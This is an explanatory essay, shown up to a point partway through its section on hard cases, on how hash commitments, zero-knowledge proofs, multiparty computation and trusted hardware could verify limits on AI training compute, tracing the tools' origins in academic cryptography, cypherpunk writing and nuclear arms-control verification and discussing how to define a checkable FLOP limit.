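# Using privacy-preserving cryptography to verify limits on AI training compute

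## The verification problem and the cryptographic tools

Training a large AI model takes specialised chips weeks or months of arithmetic. The total number of operations is the model's training compute, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute limit forbids any training run above a stated number of FLOP. A reporting threshold is milder because crossing it only triggers duties, such as notifying a regulator. Researchers have proposed that AI laboratories and governments use privacy-preserving cryptography to show that they comply with a compute limit. These mathematical methods can convince someone that a claim about secret data is true without revealing the data. The cypherpunks, privacy activists of the 1990s, championed some of the methods now proposed for oversight as defences against the state.

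Compute appeals to rule-makers because it is physical. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that this makes it easier to control than data and algorithms, the other two main inputs to AI. Rules on compute can also exempt small users. For example, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. But knowing where the chips are is not enough to establish what they were used for. A satellite photograph shows the rough size of a data centre, but the same hardware can train a model or serve an existing one to customers. Reliable evidence about training compute therefore has to come largely from whoever runs the machines.

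### The secrecy-verification dilemma

If a government accepts a limit on training compute and its rivals secretly exceed it, that government loses a strategic advantage and may gain little safety. When an interviewer asked US Vice President JD Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he answered that he did not know, since China might not pause as well. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes the exchange to show how contested one-sided restraint is. An agreement therefore requires a way to check that rivals comply.

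The same government and the laboratories in its territory have strong reasons to keep inspectors out. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, in effect has the model without paying to train it. The training data and algorithms are trade secrets, customers expect their data to stay private, and armed forces may not want a rival to know even where their chips are.

Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff and find it throughout the history of arms control. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol, in part because effective inspection might have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms. The severity of the tradeoff depends partly on how much a check reveals beyond whether the inspected party is complying. A check that revealed nothing else might involve no tradeoff. Human inspectors can't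 meet that standard, because they notice and remember things outside their brief. Cryptography might come close, at least for claims precise enough to write as a computation.

Cryptographic verification of training compute is still mostly a plan. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Treaty drafters also don't agree that verification should rely mainly on cryptography. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that four include cryptographic proof of training, while seven include on-site inspectors.

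### Who proves what to whom

Computer scientists call the party that claims to comply the prover and the party that checks the claim the verifier. These labels apply to at least three relationships, and a tool that is adequate for one may not be for another.

The first case is a laboratory that answers to its own regulator. The regulator has legal authority, and the laboratory worries mainly about leaks to competitors. For commercial models, Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks that security features already in recent Nvidia chips are probably good enough to start with. He points to a demonstration in which the AI company Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation.

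A cloud provider has a harder problem, because the secrets belong to its customers. It knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but it may not know what the chips computed. Harack and colleagues warn that it is very difficult to distinguish kinds of workload by their hardware usage, even when nobody is hiding anything. The provider would have to vouch to a regulator for work it can't see, done by a customer it may not trust either. Treaty proposals barely cover this case. Koopmanschap and Barten found that only two of the eight proposals would require compute providers to identify their customers.

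Distrust is greatest between states, and each state is both prover and verifier. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) assume that the cheater is a well-resourced government, and they doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against one. Harack is similarly wary of relying on current chip security if the United States or China tried hard to break it. The prover also has reason to be suspicious, since a monitoring device could be used to spy. Cankaya and colleagues therefore require that the prover be unable to smuggle significant amounts of information past the equipment they design, and that the verifier be unable to extract the prover's secrets through it.

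### Commitments and Merkle roots

The simplest tool is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different string, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string. A laboratory can hand over the hash of its training log today and the log next year. The verifier then hashes the log again and checks whether the strings match.

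A hash used in this way is a commitment. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025), a commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that the prover can't later open it to different data. A bare hash isn't hiding when the data is easy to guess, because the verifier can hash every likely value and compare. Practical schemes mix in a long random number to prevent this. The binding property relies on the assumption that nobody can find two files with the same hash. For parties who don't want a treaty to depend on one hash function, Harack and colleagues suggest using several in parallel.

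A commitment proves only that the data have not changed since the prover committed to them, and the data may have been false from the start.

If a laboratory committed to all the records of a training run with a single hash, it would have to reveal all of them to open any one. A Merkle tree lets it open records individually. The laboratory hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains, the Merkle root. To open a record, it gives the verifier that record and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The verifier then recomputes the path up to the root to confirm that the record belonged to the committed set. With 2<sup>20</sup> records, a little over a million, this takes 20 neighbouring hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. The other records stay hidden, provided that each includes its own random number, and the security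 assumption is the same as for a single hash. Because the verifier can choose which records to open, revealing a very small fraction provides a check on the whole set.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Opening records still reveals some information. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by convincing the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

Anna wants to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour, without telling him which one is red. Ben holds the balls behind his back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, she is right every time, which cryptographers call completeness. If they were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be one in 2<sup>20</sup>, about one in a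 million. This is soundness, the guarantee that a false claim passes only with a stated small probability. Ben never finds out which ball is red, a property called zero knowledge, because each answer tells him only whether he swapped the balls, which he already knew.

In many modern proofs, the prover sends the verifier a single file instead of exchanging messages. *PAC to the Future* (2026) gives the general form, in which the prover shows that it knows a secret *w* such that C(*x*; *w*) = *y*, where C is a computation and *x* and *y* are its public input and output. For a compute limit, *x* could contain the limit and the commitment to the training record, *w* could be the record itself, and *y* could be a one-word confirmation that the total is within the limit. Proofs of one mature type, the zk-SNARK, take up around 128 bytes. The prover does most of the computing. The verifier can check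 such a short proof in milliseconds even if the original computation took hours, according to *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026).

A proof can also cover the training itself. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes how the prover shows, for each update step, that the machine ran the model on the committed data, calculated the correction to the weights and applied it. These proofs can then be folded into one certificate for the whole run.

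The assumptions behind these proofs are less visible than those behind a hash. Most short proofs are sound only against a cheater with limited computing power. Some proof systems also need a trusted setup, in which somebody generates public parameters honestly and destroys the secrets behind them; others, such as zk-STARKs, use public randomness instead. The program must also be translated into an arithmetic circuit, a fixed network of additions and multiplications, and an error in the translation can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement. Engineers used to build each circuit by hand, which was slow and led to mistakes. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) avoids this by running an ordinary program and producing a short proof that it ran correctly, but everyone then depends on the zkVM being free of errors.

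### Secure multiparty computation

A zero-knowledge proof suits cases where one party has a secret. When several parties each have a secret and want a joint result, they can use secure multiparty computation, a protocol that lets them compute the result from their private inputs and learn only the result.

Suppose that three colleagues want to know the total of their salaries. Each splits her salary into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. Each then adds up the three numbers that she holds and announces the sum. The announced sums add up to the total of the salaries, and no single number that changed hands gives a salary away. (In practice the arithmetic wraps around at some large number, like hours on a clock, so that a share carries no hint of the size of the secret.)

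The protocol can't hide anything that can be worked out from the result. If two of the three colleagues tell each other their salaries, they can subtract both from the total to find the third. Every such protocol therefore comes with an assumption about how many participants may collude. The basic version also assumes that everyone follows the steps. Stronger versions, with what cryptographers call active security, detect or prevent departures from the protocol but require more computation or communication. Even these do not stop a participant from entering a false salary.

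### Attestation by trusted hardware

The last tool, the trusted execution environment, relies on hardware rather than mathematics. It is an isolated part of a chip meant to keep code and data from the machine's owner. Inside it, the chip computes directly on unencrypted data, which avoids the extra computation that zero-knowledge proofs require. The chip also contains a private key, which it uses to sign an attestation, a statement about which code it is running. A verifier anywhere can check the signature, and if the code is the version that both sides have reviewed, the verifier has reason to accept its output without seeing the data.

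This all depends on the key staying inside the chip and on the manufacturer having built the chip as described. Anyone who extracts the key can sign anything. *Reliable and Private Utility Signaling for Data Markets* (2025) notes that such enclaves also suffer from side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from traces such as timing or power use. The difference between the three relationships matters most here, because a laboratory and its national regulator may both be willing to trust Nvidia, while two rival states probably will not be.

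### Correct computation and true inputs

Cryptography can prove to a very high standard that a computation on given inputs was correct. Showing that the inputs accurately describe the world requires other means, but people easily confuse the two claims.

In an election, a proof could establish that the announced result is the exact sum of the ballots in the box, but it would be just as valid if somebody had stuffed the box the night before. Similarly, suppose the limit on training compute is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and a laboratory uses three times as much. It could commit to a log of only the first quarter of the run and prove that the logged operations add up to less than the limit. That proof would be sound even though the full run exceeded the limit. A stricter proof could require the logged steps to lead to the committed final weights, but the laboratory could then commit to the partly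 trained model and conceal the finished one.

Most research addresses the first claim. Balan and colleagues describe existing proofs of training as showing honest execution "given a set of inputs", and treat the authenticity of the raw data as a separate stage. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) also finds that most work assumes the datasets are legitimate. This approach is reasonable for a company that wants to assure its customers, but it leaves out the most likely way to cheat on a compute limit, which is to underreport training.

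Baker and colleagues use this distinction in their account of verification. A verifier has to establish that declared work is as described and obeys the rules, and also that no undeclared work took place, whether in known data centres or in hidden ones. The second task is harder because a state can prove that it has a capability by using it, but no single demonstration proves that it lacks one. The finite number of chips helps because, as Harack and colleagues observe, the more of a known stock of computing power the declared work accounts for, the less remains for anything else. This accounting is reliable only if the record comes from a physical anchor, a device outside the prover's sole control, such as a tap on the data centre's network cables. Even then, it covers only the machines that the verifier knows about.

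The parties first state the limit as a condition that a computer can check. The prover records the training run as it happens and commits to the record, then proves that the record is consistent and within the limit. If a zero-knowledge proof takes too much computation, the parties can instead rerun parts of the work on a neutral cluster that both trust, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes. Where a limit applies to several rivals together, the rivals add up their figures using secure multiparty computation. Physical anchors tie the record to real machines, and inspectors deal with undeclared compute and unexplained failures.

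## Where the tools came from: academic cryptography, cypherpunks and arms control

University researchers invented zero-knowledge proofs and secure multiparty computation before the cypherpunks existed as a group. American weapons scientists were also working on cryptography for checking treaties with the Soviet Union by the late 1970s, more than a decade before the group first met. It therefore seems only partly ironic for governments to enforce limits with tools that the cypherpunks promoted as protection from governments.

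### Academic origins

Secure computation began with a puzzle about two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without telling each other how much they own. In *Protocols for Secure Computations* (1982), the computer scientist Andrew Yao showed how they could find out by exchanging encrypted messages. He suggested uses such as secret voting and private database queries. Other researchers later extended the idea to larger groups and to any calculation.

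Three years later, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero knowledge in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*. They asked how much a proof must reveal beyond the truth of the statement, and found problems in number theory for which it need not reveal anything more. In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson generalized the result by showing that if secure encryption exists, any statement with a proof that a computer can check quickly also has a zero-knowledge proof. One such statement is "The operations in this committed log add up to less than the limit", so a laboratory could in principle have proved it in zero knowledge forty years ago, although this would have taken an absurd amount of computation.

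David Chaum's *Security without Identification: Transaction Systems to Make Big Brother Obsolete* (1985) added a political argument to this work, none of which had been about resisting the state. Chaum worried that organisations would use computers to combine their records of a person's purchases, movements and contacts. He proposed that people use a different pseudonym with each organisation, so that the organisations couldn't match their files. Even this paper, the most political of the early ones, combined privacy with a way of checking claims. Someone could show one organisation a credential from another, for example to prove to a shop that her bank vouched for her, without letting the two link her pseudonyms. Chaum also meant the system to protect the organisations, because customers couldn't forge credentials.

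### What the cypherpunks expected

Eric Hughes, John Gilmore and Tim May founded the Cypherpunks in 1992. Elon University describes the group as a mixture of cryptographers, privacy advocates and digital anarchists who argued on a very busy mailing list.

Their best-known text, *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto* (May, 1992), is older than the group. When May posted it to the list, he said it dated from mid-1988. He had handed it out that year at Crypto '88, a conference of cryptographers, and read it aloud at the group's founding meeting in September 1992. The manifesto lists "zero-knowledge interactive proof systems" beside public-key encryption among the methods on which his revolution would depend. May wrote that the technology had existed in theory for a decade and that the work had so far centred on academic conferences, which the US National Security Agency (NSA) watched closely. He thought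 networks and personal computers had only recently become fast enough to use it.

May expected people to trade and sign contracts without knowing each other's legal identity, and without anyone being able to trace them. He thought this would "alter completely the nature of government regulation" and the ability to tax. He conceded that many of the state's objections would be valid, since the same methods would let people sell national secrets and even run markets for assassinations, but he didn't believe these objections would stop the technology from spreading.

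May also predicted that cryptography would cut through "the barbed wire around intellectual property". An AI laboratory that proved its compliance in zero knowledge would be using one of his favourite tools for the opposite purpose, to protect its intellectual property.

Hughes was more moderate and did not predict the end of taxation. In *A Cypherpunk's Manifesto*, dated 9 March 1993, he defined privacy as the power "to selectively reveal oneself to the world". He wanted people to be able to buy a magazine or send an email without disclosing more than the transaction required. His tools were encryption, anonymous mail forwarding, digital signatures and electronic money. He did not mention zero-knowledge proofs or multiparty computation. He claimed only that states could not suppress cryptography, because their laws apply only within their borders and nobody can destroy software that has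 spread widely enough. He also thought that privacy had to be part of a social contract, since it depends on other people's cooperation.

The manifestos are weak evidence that the cypherpunks championed both of the main tools now proposed for compute limits, because May championed zero-knowledge proofs but neither man named multiparty computation. When a reader of the Extropians list, a futurist discussion group, later asked how zero-knowledge proofs worked mathematically, May (1993) replied with an explanatory essay, *MATH*, which he also sent to the Cypherpunks.

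The group's larger contribution was fighting for everyone's right to use strong cryptography. US law at the time treated encryption software as a munition that needed an export licence. In April 1993 the government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while government agencies held copies of the keys. The cypherpunks opposed both policies. Hughes had already announced that they would write encryption software and publish it for anyone in the world to use.

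### Sensors on the other side's territory

Government work on these tools began with efforts to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests, which would have required each superpower to place seismometers on the other's territory. The country receiving the data, which treaty engineers called the monitor, needed to know that the readings came unaltered from its own sensor. The host, the country where the sensor stood, wanted to read everything the device sent in case it was also being used for spying. Ordinary encryption would have satisfied the monitor, but it would have alarmed the host by making the data unreadable.

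Gustavus Simmons worked on this problem at Sandia National Laboratories, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons 1985) describes an approach called authentication without secrecy. The sensor encrypts each message with a secret key. The host has a second key that can only decrypt, so it can read each message before passing it on but can't replace it with a false one. In Simmons's example, a genuine message consists of 48 bits of data followed by 16 zeros. If the host made up an encrypted message at random, the chance that it would decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros is 1 in 2<sup>16</sup>, or 65,536.

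The mathematics needed physical safeguards as well. *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020), a textbook chapter by the security engineer Ross Anderson, describes how the designers put the seismometers in a steel tube, lowered it into a drill hole and filled the hole with concrete, so that the instruments would probably register any attempt to dig them out. Random inspections provided a further check.

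A country caught by its own signed data could claim that an official had defected with the signing key and forged the message. To prevent this, the designers had the package generate its own keys after both sides had sealed it, so that no official ever held them. Each side would also suspect hidden functions in equipment that the other had built, so some proposals called for the builder to supply several devices and let the other side choose some to take apart.

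In 1988, the year of May's manifesto, Simmons announced that the problem was solved. His *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* described a scheme that linked two or more authentication channels, so that each party had to trust only the part it had contributed. Nobody could forge data undetected unless all the parties colluded, and an outside arbiter could check the result. But Simmons assumed that a working sensor system already existed and that the only way to cheat was to tamper with its data. The scheme would have authenticated the readings of a seismometer even if someone had packed it in foam to block ground motion.

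Sandia kept developing the idea. In 1996, Draelos's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* recommended public-key authentication for all critical stations in the planned international network. Three years later, *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* described a demonstration in which a station that samples the air for radioactive particles signed its messages and a data centre verified them. The comprehensive test ban has never entered into force, and cryptography is not central to the nuclear agreements that do operate. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), verification of the nonproliferation treaties starts with states declaring how much nuclear material they have and where it is.

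### A hidden channel in the signatures

Simmons's most influential discovery came from a plan to count missiles. Simmons (1998) recalled in *The history of subliminal channels* that in 1978 the United States was considering how to let the Soviet Union verify the number of Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. In Anderson's account, giant trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among the silos. A Soviet sensor in each silo would detect whether a missile was present, sign that single bit and send it to Moscow through an American monitoring facility.

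The plan was safe only if no other information travelled with the bit. Ten more bits could identify any one of the silos, because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Simmons realised that the signature itself could carry those ten bits.

The simplest version needs an encryption scheme in which every message has two valid encrypted forms. The host decrypts whichever form it receives, finds the expected message and lets it through. The receiver also notices which form arrived, and so learns one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel because the host can read every message but can't detect the extra bit.

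Digital signatures can hide much more. In the ElGamal scheme, which Simmons analysed in his 1985 paper, a prime *p* and a number *w* are public, and the signer has a secret key *u*. To sign a message *m*, the signer picks a random number *r*, computes *x* = *w*<sup>*r*</sup> mod *p*, and finds the *y* for which

*m* = *ux* + *ry* mod (*p* − 1).

The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*), and anyone can check it using the signer's public key. But nobody can check that *r* was random. A dishonest signer can use a secret message *m*\* in its place, and an accomplice who knows *u* can recover it:

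*m*\* = *y*<sup>−1</sup>(*m* − *ux*) mod (*p* − 1).

The hidden message can be about as long as the visible one. The accomplice must know the signer's secret key and could therefore also forge signatures, but that hardly matters when the same government built the sensor and receives its reports.

Anderson describes a cruder method for the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a later US standard. The signer tries random numbers until the bits at ten agreed positions in the signature match the hidden bits, which takes about a thousand attempts on average. His remedy is a signature scheme that uses no random number, such as RSA, so each message has only one possible signature.

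The United States never carried out the missile plan. In ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Klaus Schmeh reports that Simmons blamed the cost rather than the flaw, and that the NSA thought the flaw would be easy to prevent in practice. One of Schmeh's readers doubted that the arms agreement of the time restricted Minuteman missiles in this way, and Schmeh wondered whether Simmons had confused them with the later MX missile. Anyone can confirm from the equations that the channel works, even if the anecdote is wrong in places.

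A verification device in an AI data centre would pose the same danger as in the missile case, with far more than ten bits of secret information at stake. Cankaya and colleagues require that neither side be able to smuggle information through the monitoring equipment.

The cypherpunks knew about this work. In July 1993 a member posted the opening of Simmons's new paper, *Subliminal Channels in the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA)* (1993), which called the US standard "the most hospitable setting for subliminal communications" yet discovered. The poster had received the paper in an envelope with no return address, along with a note claiming that Simmons had resigned from Sandia over it. People who knew Simmons denied this. In 1997 another message, *Seismic Data Authenticator*, referred the list to a 185-page Sandia report on the treaty sensors' authentication device and noted that the report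 criticised algorithms supplied by the NSA.

The Cypherpunks do not seem to have resented the use of cryptography for treaties. In *nuclear arming codes*, Gilmore (2014), a founder of the group, praised the government scientist Simmons as "key to making the test-ban treaties work", with sensors that helped states inspect each other but could report only what a treaty allowed. That praise is generous, since the comprehensive ban is not in force.

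### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Zero-knowledge proofs came to arms control later, and for a different reason. Treaties have mostly limited missiles, bombers and submarines, which inspectors can count. A treaty that limited warheads would require inspectors to confirm that an object was a real warhead without learning its design, which is among a nuclear state's most closely guarded secrets.

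Most earlier proposals relied on an information barrier, an electronic device that measures the warhead and shows the inspector only a pass or a fail. Glaser, Barak and Goldston objected in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that such barriers complicate the equipment and make it difficult to certify. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains that each side also has a reason for suspicion, because the inspector might extract the secret data from the device and the owner might rig it to pass a harmless dummy.

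Alexander Glaser, a Princeton engineer, told the computer scientist David Dobkin over lunch that he wanted to verify a warhead without learning anything about it. Dobkin said computer scientists called this a zero-knowledge proof.

The team explained their method with marbles. Alice has two cups and wants to show Bob that they contain the same number of marbles without telling him the number. She prepares two buckets, each holding 100 marbles minus the number in a cup. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. If both buckets hold 100, he has evidence that the cups matched, but he hasn't learned how many marbles were in them. If the cups differed, Alice could hide this only by guessing Bob's choice when she prepared the buckets, and she would guess wrong half the time.

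In the warhead version, described by Glaser and Goldston (2015), neutrons replace the marbles. The host starts with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine and calculates the image neutrons would make after passing through it. It then secretly preloads the negative of that image into two arrays of bubble detectors, which form bubbles when neutrons hit them. The inspector randomly chooses which array to place behind the reference warhead and which behind the item under test. Neutrons pass through both objects, and the new bubbles add to the preloaded ones. If the items are the same, every detector ends up with about the same total (5,000 in the team's simulations), and the inspector sees a blank picture. A host who substitutes a dummy and doctors one array to match it has an even chance of being caught in each round, so the inspector can have at least 95% confidence after five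 rounds.

The inspectors' equipment never contains the secret measurement, so it needs no barrier to conceal it. But the method shows only that two objects match, so if the reference warhead is a fake, a matching fake will pass. The inspectors have to establish by other means that the reference is real, for instance by choosing it themselves from a deployed missile.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, published in *Nature* in 2014, relied on calculations, which indicated that the method could detect the removal of material from a test object without revealing anything about an unaltered one. In a physical test two years later, Sébastien Philippe and colleagues compared real objects without exposing sensitive information about them, according to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*. The objects were arrangements of metal cubes rather than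 weapons held by a suspicious army.

No treaty appears to have used the method. Glaser told Princeton Alumni Weekly that negotiators had not yet taken up verifying warheads, partly because it might expose classified information. His team had set out to remove that obstacle, but a technical answer to the secrecy problem has not been enough to bring about an agreement.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff with the idea of zero knowledge and say their own work on applying it to weapons began in 2012. The idea passed from academic cryptography to arms control without going through the cypherpunks.

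### How AI governance took up the tools

In 2020, Miles Brundage and 57 co-authors from universities, AI companies and other organisations published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They were concerned that outsiders couldn't check AI developers' promises about safety, fairness and privacy, and they proposed ten mechanisms for making such claims verifiable. These included secure hardware and privacy-preserving machine learning, which includes computing on encrypted data. They also recommended that at least one laboratory measure the computing power used in a single project in great detail. The paper therefore contained the main components of a verified compute limit but did not combine them. It discussed encryption mainly as a way to protect data, and precise measurement as something for laboratories to learn how to do.

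A second paper from the same year, *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, by OpenMined founder Andrew Trask and others, described the problem more generally. It argued that people often have to choose between privacy and oversight only because information comes in bundles. For example, a bank that asks for a passport to check a customer's age also learns her name and place of birth. Structured transparency means arranging a flow of information so that the recipient learns what the purpose requires and nothing more.

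Trask and his co-authors broke this down into five parts. Input privacy lets someone compute on data without seeing it, which secure multiparty computation can provide. Output privacy limits what the recipient can infer from the result. Output verification shows that the computation was correct, which a zero-knowledge proof can do. Input verification shows that the data were authentic. Flow governance determines who may change the rules. For a compute limit, input verification is the hardest part, as the example of the incomplete training log showed.

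Neither paper traces these methods to the cypherpunks, and a connection would be speculation. Academic cryptographers had published the methods decades earlier, and by 2020 companies and research groups had built working software for several of them. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit applied the general principles to training runs, proposing that developers record their runs so that inspectors could check samples.

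### How far the irony holds

May's case is the most ironic, because he expected zero-knowledge proofs to help people escape regulation, and regulators might now use them to enforce a rule that would otherwise depend on trust. If they succeed, he will have been wrong to predict that the technology would favour only one side.

It is much weaker for Hughes. A laboratory that proves it stayed within a limit and discloses nothing else is selectively revealing itself, which is what he wanted cryptography to make possible. But his manifesto was about individuals, and he expected no favours from governments or large corporations. He also wanted people to choose what they revealed, whereas a treaty would make the proof compulsory.

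In 1990, two years before the Cypherpunks first met, Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* listed the uses engineers had found for public-key cryptography. It put counterfeit-proof currency next to detectors for a nuclear test ban, so there is hardly any irony in using the tools themselves for arms control.

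## Writing a compute limit as a statement that can be checked

Simmons's missile sensor only had to report whether a silo held a missile, and both sides knew what that meant. A limit on training compute needs much more careful wording, because cryptography can't make a vague rule checkable. In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six American technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which reads "we believe each company should implement" four layers of controls and audits. A former US government negotiator objects in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that "believe" and "should" are unfalsifiable. Before anyone can prove compliance with a compute limit, the parties have to agree on what to count, over which period, on which machines, and how much the verifier learns.

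### What to count

The usual estimate is for a dense model, which uses all its parameters, or weights, for every token, a word or piece of a word. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

6 × parameters × training tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which matches the published figure quoted by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

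A verifier who counted chips instead would get a higher figure. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed they would have finished in 27 days. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40% of full speed the run would have taken 68 days. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and by 68 days gives 9.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, two and a half times the formula's result. Either method could work, but if the rule doesn't specify one, the parties may disagree about whether anyone broke it.

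The number format matters too. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, so a laboratory could switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers and claim that each operation counts for half. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) closes this loophole by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The parties would also have to decide whether to count repeated work. To save memory, laboratories often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later, which can add about a third to the arithmetic without training the model any further.

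### When to count and what to reveal

Suppose that *X* is the limit, *F*<sub>0</sub> is the compute already spent on the starting model, and *f*<sub>1</sub> to *f*<sub>*T*</sub> are the operations in each step of the new run. The prover has to show that

*F*<sub>0</sub> + *f*<sub>1</sub> + *f*<sub>2</sub> + … + *f*<sub>*T*</sub> ≤ *X*

and that these steps lead from the committed starting weights to the committed final weights, on whichever machines they ran.

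The period needs a definition because training is usually interrupted. When a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, the rule has to specify whether the lost steps count. A proof that arrives after the last step comes too late to prevent a violation, so the parties could instead require interim proofs, for instance with a running FLOP counter that the prover updates at each step.

The verifier could learn only whether the total is within the limit *X*. But if it can repeat the question with different limits, it could halve the possible range each time and narrow the total to about a thousandth of the original range in ten questions. The parties should therefore fix *X* in advance.

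### Thresholds in law, caps in draft treaties

The numbers in current law are reporting thresholds rather than limits. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. Its provider must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's risks, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and requires their largest developers to publish safety frameworks. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, which is above the European threshold and below the Californian one, but neither law would have stopped Meta from training it or a model ten times larger. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that enforcement of the European threshold relies on developers' self-reports.

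Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for a US federal law also uses compute to decide which developers have duties. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The company wants to switch to capability thresholds later, because it expects dangerous models to need less compute over time.

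Actual caps on training compute exist only in drafts. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. A later, more detailed draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would have no oversight.

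The cap is strict. Training Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much compute as it allows, and even DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for its economical training, took about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A zero-knowledge proof about FLOP alone could replace only part of the inspection. For the supervised runs, the draft requires access to all the training code and data, partly so that inspectors can check that the developer uses only approved techniques, which such a proof would not show.

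Most proposals from autumn 2026 limit something other than FLOP per run. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory safety thresholds and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps to develop its successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligence. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a group of researchers proposes stopping the production of chips that can train models and allowing only chips built to run approved ones. ptd's *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (2026) notes that other plans limit the share of a company's compute that goes to research, often to less than 20%.

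### Hard cases

The simple formula describes one dense model trained on a fixed set of text in one place. Frontier training now differs from this in several ways. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues exclude three of them from the first version of their proof system: reinforcement learning, mixture-of-experts models and runs spread over several data centres.

In reinforcement learning, which now often follows pre-training on text, the model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them and the developer uses the scores to adjust the weights. Generating an attempt takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, but there can be many attempts. If a developer generates eight attempts of equal length and trains on one, generation takes 16 operations per parameter for each token in the chosen attempt and training takes six. A count that leaves out generation would miss nearly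 three-quarters of the operations. The treaty draft's definition of a training run includes reinforcement learning, but it doesn't settle whether generating the attempts counts.

Synthetic data raises a similar problem, because one model writes text that another then trains on. A recital of the EU AI Act includes the compute used to generate synthetic data in a model's cumulative compute. But a laboratory may use the same data for several models, or train on answers it produced for paying customers. A rule could count all of that compute toward every model that uses the data, which counts some work several times, or divide it among them, which gives laboratories a reason to invent extra models to share it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, avoid the choice by counting compute for a whole company. They have a separate category for answers that were produced for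 customers and later used in training.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so the formula should count only the parameters used per token. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion per token, so counting all of them would overstate its training compute about thirtyfold. The prover would therefore have to show how many parameters were used for each token.

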